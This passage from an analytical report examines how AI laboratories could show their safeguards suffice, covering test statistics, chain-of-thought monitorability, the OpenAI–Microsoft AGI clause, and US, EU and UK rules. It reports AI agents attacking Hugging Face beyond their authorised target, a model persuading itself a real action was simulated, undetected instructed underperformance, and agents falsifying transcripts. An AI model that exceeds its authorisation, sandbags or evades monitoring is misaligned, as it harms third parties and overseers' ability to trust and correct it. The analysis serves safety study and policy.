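A system that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. If people used it a million times a day, it would fail about 10,000 times a day. A system that passes all 300 trials could have a much lower failure rate, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that.

| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at a million uses a day |
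|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

Showing that one model is safer than another takes far fewer trials. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Ten independent cases without a failure would be enough to show a real improvement, because a model with Sol's failure rate would pass all ten only about once in 700 attempts. But those ten cases couldn't rule out a failure rate of 26%.

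The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. A test with only solvable tasks would therefore have missed most of the behaviour that led to the attack.

Agents that share what they learn don't behave independently. One agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do, so testing them one at a time reveals little about the group. Deliberate attackers are even harder to account for, because they don't pick requests at random. If 1% of requests get past a safeguard, attackers will search for those requests and use them repeatedly.

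### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it classifies a trial as a likely test. Suppose it does this in 270 of 300 trials and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 30 show how it would act in real use, and 30 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

Both breaches show that a model's beliefs about a test can affect what it does. OpenAI's agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found them, which is partly why many kept attacking Hugging Face. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself, incorrectly, that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026.

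Researchers can make tests more realistic. A March 2026 study described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* measured how easily its audits could be distinguished from real use, and tested the effect of giving the auditing system resources from a real deployment. If a good judge can only guess whether a transcript comes from an audit or real use, the model being tested will probably find it hard to tell too, although a more capable model might notice clues that the judge missed.

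Realistic tests, however, need stronger containment than obviously artificial ones. The harder it is for a model to distinguish a test from reality, the more damage it may do if the test environment turns out to be connected to the outside world. In Anthropic's tests, one of the fictional companies shared its name with a real company's website, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real company.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

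If tests before release can't show that a model's safeguards are sufficient, a laboratory can monitor the model afterwards. Much of that monitoring depends on reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper describing this method as valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo points out.

Astra's system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (The Stack). Astra includes less incriminating information in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what it writes there, scoring 60.9% on this control to Sol's 16.1% (Forkast). When testers instructed Astra to underperform, it did so and the monitors did not detect it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects monitoring the chain of thought to become less effective as models do more computation without writing it out, according to Business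 Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

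A fall in flags is hard to interpret when monitoring has also become harder, because monitors may be catching a smaller share of bad actions. If they caught 90% of Sol's bad actions and only 45% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many correct flags for the same amount of misbehaviour. Such a large drop in the share caught seems unlikely, because OpenAI's monitors also cover a model's actions, and deleting a file leaves evidence even if the model never mentions it. But OpenAI would need to measure the share of each model's bad actions that its monitors miss to know how much of the improvement is real.

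A laboratory could show that its safeguards are sufficient by planting known violations in realistic transcripts and counting how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught all of 300 independent examples of one kind of violation, their miss rate for that kind would probably be below 1%. The result would not apply to kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

### Checks have changed decisions

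Safety checks have also led companies to give up things they wanted. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was sometimes dishonest and was willing to act without permission. OpenAI could have described these as minor flaws in a more capable product. The decision suggests that pre-release tests can detect some forms of misalignment, and that OpenAI will sometimes act on the results.

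The pauses in training are weaker evidence for the tests because they followed real incidents. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August after the breach of Hugging Face, and InfoCom cites a TechCrunch report linking the September pause in training and testing to a series of security incidents. Still, the pauses show that a laboratory can respond to a failure before it becomes a catastrophe. According to Brockman, OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

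In its August risk report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic says that work with outside testers at American and British government institutes has materially improved its security.

Some fixes appear to work well. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during its hacking test. Anthropic had Claude develop ways to reduce alignment failures, with encouraging results. But Anthropic cautions that the failures it studied were narrower than those in real products, and that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to capture. It also didn't check whether the improvements would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

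A laboratory that sometimes rejects its own models deserves more trust when it approves one. Suppose one new model in five has a serious hidden flaw, and the laboratory's tests catch 80% of the flawed models while wrongly rejecting 10% of the sound ones. A model that passes then has about a 5% chance of being flawed, down from 20%. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on what the flaw could do, and no laboratory knows what share of its flawed models its tests catch.

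### How aviation and nuclear power show safety

OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. Those industries can't rely on testing alone either. To show by flight tests that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without one, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years.

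Aircraft engineers combine evidence about parts instead. If each of two independent control systems fails about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the systems are independent, so engineers look for anything that could disable both, such as a shared power supply. Nuclear engineers use similar methods to trace how a broken pipe or a loss of power could lead to a meltdown. Even so, the tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 disabled backup power at several reactors at once, and three of them melted down.

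The same reasoning is harder to apply to AI. A model and its monitor may share a blind spot if they have similar training. Unlike a cracked pipe, an agent can also search for gaps between safeguards. OpenAI's agents combined several unreported flaws, so multiplying the failure rates of the separate barriers would have badly underestimated the risk.

The aviation industry also learns from independent accident investigations. According to The Decoder, METR has called for similar investigations of AI misbehaviour, which would examine whether training had reinforced it and whether the developer's fixes would address its causes. METR's own work on the Hugging Face breach was more limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded the company's planned fixes. The team left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation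 had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated.

### What could count as sufficient

Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. To make a strong case, a laboratory would have to specify which harm the case rules out, which use it covers and what failure rate it allows. The laboratory would also need tests that the model doesn't identify as tests, a measured miss rate for its monitors, and proof that every safeguard is running wherever the company claims. People with no stake in the result should be able to repeat the important checks.

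A laboratory may already be able to show that its safeguards are sufficient for limited uses. Suppose a company uses a model 100 times a month to draft reports, and a person can correct any mistake before it does harm. If 300 realistic trials produced no serious errors, the company could expect at most about one a month, which may be acceptable. The same evidence would be far too little for a system that runs a power grid or helps to train its successor, because one failure could be irreversible.

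Real use can add evidence that laboratory tests can't provide, as OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues. After three million monitored uses without a serious failure, a company could estimate that the failure rate is below about one in a million, provided that the monitors would have caught any failure and that later uses resemble earlier ones. But that evidence applies to one model. OpenAI began releasing Astra only eight weeks after it opened GPT-5.6 to the public, so it had to start collecting much of it again.

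## Who decides, and what binds the decision

Even if a laboratory produced excellent evidence about its safeguards, somebody would still have to decide whether they were good enough and have the power to enforce that decision. For almost seven years, one decision about AGI had legal force. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a finding that OpenAI had built AGI would have reduced Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. The companies ended that arrangement in April 2026. Laboratories now operate mostly under promises they can change on their own, and under a few laws that apply above certain levels of computing power or revenue.

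### AGI as a contract term

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from that date to its end.

| Version | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's definition was the only published one | OpenAI's board, under terms OpenAI later published | Microsoft's commercial rights would not have covered AGI |
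| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | As before |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the companies did not publish | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify | Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

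The first version suited OpenAI's structure at the time, when a nonprofit board controlled the company and investors' returns were capped. But it left OpenAI to decide a question in which it had a large financial interest, because declaring AGI would have let the company keep its most valuable technology. The Charter's definition is also loose enough that Microsoft could have disputed any declaration for years.

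The $100 billion figure, which The Information reported, gave Microsoft some protection against an early declaration of AGI. It was the most profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. In effect, OpenAI could not declare AGI until it had systems that could generate enough profit to pay those investors in full.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, though those rights were due to expire in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". In the announcement, OpenAI didn't explain who would choose the experts or decide which guardrails were appropriate.

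The expert panel could have refused to confirm AGI if OpenAI had declared it too early, but it would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet. That was a sensible design for a contract, because Microsoft stood to lose from a declaration, but an undeclared system is probably the greater worry for the public.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. Greg Brockman said at the Astra launch that the term no longer triggered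 anything in a contract, which supports Willison's inference.

### Why a profit test answers no safety question

The $100 billion test made some sense as a way to divide money. It was also more concrete than the Charter's definition, but less concrete than it looks. The reported wording doesn't specify a period, and a system that earns $5 billion a year in profit would generate $100 billion in 20 years but not in five. Profit also depends on prices. If a rival halved its prices, a system that had qualified as AGI in March might no longer qualify in June, even though the system itself had not changed.

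A profit test would also be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A chatbot that sells advertising to a billion people could earn $100 billion without being able to break into computer systems, while a model that could disable hospital networks might earn nothing because its owner judged it too dangerous to sell. Restrictions like those OpenAI placed on Astra's hacking abilities reduce the income from a dangerous model, so greater caution would move a company further from the contractual threshold.

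The expert panel was similarly limited. Its task was to verify that a system was AGI. Confirmation would have transferred money and intellectual property between two companies, but it would not have required OpenAI to protect the model's weights or delay its release.

### The pledge to stop competing

The Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI, and to assist it instead, affects safety more directly. If two laboratories are each three months from finishing, neither can spend six months on testing without losing the race. If one joins the other, the combined project can take six months to test, provided no third laboratory is close behind.

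The suggested trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, is easier to meet than "close to building AGI" implies. A rival with a 29% chance of success each year has about an even chance over two years (1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.5). Reasonable people will also estimate that chance differently, and whether the trigger is met can depend on how their estimates are combined. If three well-informed forecasters put a rival's two-year chance at 35%, 48% and 70%, the average of 51% meets the trigger but the median of 48% does not.

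Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years. If OpenAI believed that forecast and considered Anthropic safety-conscious, it would have to ask whether the pledge already applied. It could answer that "powerful AI" isn't the Charter's AGI, that Anthropic isn't ahead, or that the forecast is wrong. OpenAI would judge each point itself, and no outsider has a contract that would let them challenge its answer.

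OpenAI might find the pledge difficult to keep even in good faith. Its investors have paid for a company that competes, competition law generally forbids leading rivals from agreeing not to compete, and the rival would have to accept the help. Still, the pledge commits OpenAI to a principle few companies accept, that it is better for someone else to build the product than for everyone to rush. OpenAI's recent proposals for shared limits also come from a concern about racing, but they would slow every laboratory instead of having one stop competing.

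### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

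The reasoning is strongest for misuse. Suppose 100 criminals want help with an attack, and 90 can already get it from a rival's unprotected model. OpenAI's restrictions then stop at most 10 of them, but still block as many legitimate users as before. Looser rules might reduce safety only slightly and help defenders.

The reasoning is much weaker for models that act against their developers' wishes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been just as dangerous if another company's agents had also been loose. If two laboratories each have an independent 1% chance a year of a serious escape, the chance of at least one escape is almost 2%, so the second laboratory nearly doubles the risk.

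Critics also worry that OpenAI's safeguards could weaken gradually. Its promise to stay more protective than the least careful rival sets no fixed minimum, because each new release by a careless company can lower the standard again. OpenAI must announce every adjustment, which makes any weakening visible, but it also decides whether the conditions for an adjustment are met.

Anthropic dropped a more basic commitment in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the safeguards the company had ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

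Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, those with weaker protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This is a serious argument, since one company's pause doesn't stop others from building their models. Anthropic also replaced the pledge with published risk reports and a roadmap, which outsiders can examine even when no pause is being considered.

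Critics reply that the pledge was most useful when rivals were close, because a company is most tempted to continue then. Amodei himself says that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a "significant lead" means more than that, the condition for pausing will seldom be met. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

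That headline proved too sweeping, because OpenAI paused some training in August and September, and Anthropic postponed its next model in November. But each company chose when to stop and when to resume. A company that keeps those choices can respond sensibly to new evidence, but it can also stop doing so when the cost gets too high.

### What the law requires

Laws mostly do not define AGI. They start from facts that a company can establish before it finishes training, such as how many calculations the training run needs.

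| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations; the European Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or reach | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |
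| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; the fuller duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
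| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A company's signature | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | None in law | September 2026 |

None of these triggers refers to AGI. The EU's criteria for designating a model come closest, because they include the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new, distinct tasks. The Commission can therefore consider much of what researchers mean by AGI without deciding whether a model is AGI.

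Computing power is easy to measure, and the thresholds are low enough to cover every large laboratory. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, passes the EU's threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29. But the number of operations used in training is a weak measure of a model's danger. If a better training method produced the same abilities with a twentieth of the computing power, a model that had needed 10²⁷ operations would need only 5 × 10²⁵, and would no longer trigger the American laws.

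A revenue test spares small companies the paperwork, but it is a stranger choice because a laboratory could spend $20 billion developing a superintelligence, sell nothing, and avoid most of the duties under California and New York law.

The laws also differ in what an official can do. The Commission can order a company to take a model off the European market. But its powers mainly concern models supplied there, so a model that stays inside a laboratory can fall outside them. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks of using models internally, but neither California nor New York requires anyone to approve a model.

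SB 53 makes a company's own promises partly enforceable, because the attorney general can act if a large developer breaks its published framework. The company can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a law, Anthropic would have to explain dropping a pledge to pause, but nobody could make it keep the pledge.

Illinois has a third law in this group, SB 315. The state legislature passed the frontier safety bill shortly before a federal draft appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lists SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a closely related statute.

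*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, compared state bills with international rules up to June 2026. It found that the strictest bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. These laws may change little at the most careful laboratories, but they stop others from doing less.

California's legislature passed four more bills in 2026, and they were awaiting the governor's decision when OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September. Lehane (2026) describes them for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 covers companion chatbots used by children, and AB 1864 would make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards. AB 1864 doesn't depend on any fact about a model,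 so it would work equally well against someone using an old model, a foreign one or a textbook.

The White House Accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary, and a signatory that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment but no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left room for later regulation.

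### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of duties, each adding to the one before.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
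| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time |

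The bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it would apply to some laboratories that have just begun selling their products. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation. The summary includes no power to lower them, which would be more useful if training became much more efficient.

The verification organisation would judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. This gives "enough" a meaning, but it lets a more useful model be more dangerous. If a model brought $50 billion of benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe was below 5%. With $200 billion of benefits, the limit would be 20%. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who would suffer the catastrophe.

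The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer challenged an order, the Secretary would have to justify it. Defying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $10 million is about 7% of daily revenue.

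The bar for such an order is high. A catastrophic risk means a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control. It is much less clear that the early warnings in May and June would have justified an order to stop the tests.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally,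 that excludes a brand-new model, which has no revenue from the previous year. The bill also covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to other people. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and ban superintelligence. Their bill defines it by what a system can do, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The criteria include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to operate when a person tries to shut it down. These are easier to test than "smarter than humans". But AI systems already do the first two to some extent, so a court would need to know how capable a system must be to meet each criterion, and whether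 it has to meet them all.

Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws has become one of the main obstacles. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would keep more protective state laws in force, but she had not released the text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Politico reported that the new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement,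 and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

It may be hard to tell whether a federal or a state law protects people more. Suppose the federal law requires an annual audit and incident reports within 15 days, while a state law requires no audit but sets a 24-hour deadline for reports. Neither is stricter in every respect. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective.

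Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. They would need many more Republicans to override a veto by Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

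### Britain's proposed compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants an international agreement. On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
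- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails don't mention AGI or set a capability threshold that would require action. Burnham is concerned about AI recursively improving itself without human involvement. He relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which is highly uncertain but believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The institute also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

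The institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. These may matter more than the compact's general language, because laboratories and regulators could use them without waiting for a treaty. The Manchester summit is on 27–28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*), and Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long. His government has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

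G20 agreements are normally political commitments that no court enforces. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that America's counterpart to the British institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

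### Whether the rules should be binding

OpenAI's adjustment clause and Anthropic's dropped pledge are the best argument for binding rules. Both companies said they couldn't hold to a strict standard while rivals ignored it. A law that applied to every American laboratory would remove much of that excuse. It would also let someone outside the company decide whether a condition had been met.

OpenAI now accepts much of this. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and calls for mandatory national requirements on testing, security and incident reporting. He says OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills but changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. He also wants companies to notify an organisation promptly if their models break into its systems, whereas Hugging Face had to discover the attack for itself in July.

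Much of the industry's opposition is to having many sets of rules, which a single national law could avoid while still being strict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state requirements cost small companies most and could lead some to withdraw from a state (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

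A stronger objection is that lawmakers will choose the wrong rule and then be unable to change it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, criticised a proposal to override state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was defending the states, but a federal threshold can go out of date just as quickly. The research group LawAI called the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal attempt so far, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

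The White House takes competition with China more seriously than any other objection to regulation. American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories, and a long delay could erase the American lead. That is a good reason to be careful with rules that stop development. It is a much weaker reason to oppose audits and incident reports, which take staff time but needn't delay a training run.

The power to halt a model is harder to justify, because officials may know less about the model than the company does, and they could be wrong or act for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act limits the damage by making orders expire and letting companies challenge them. A mistaken provisional order would delay a laboratory by at most 45 days, less than the delay Anthropic agreed to on its own in November. If officials had no such power and a company misjudged a dangerous model, the harm might be irreversible.
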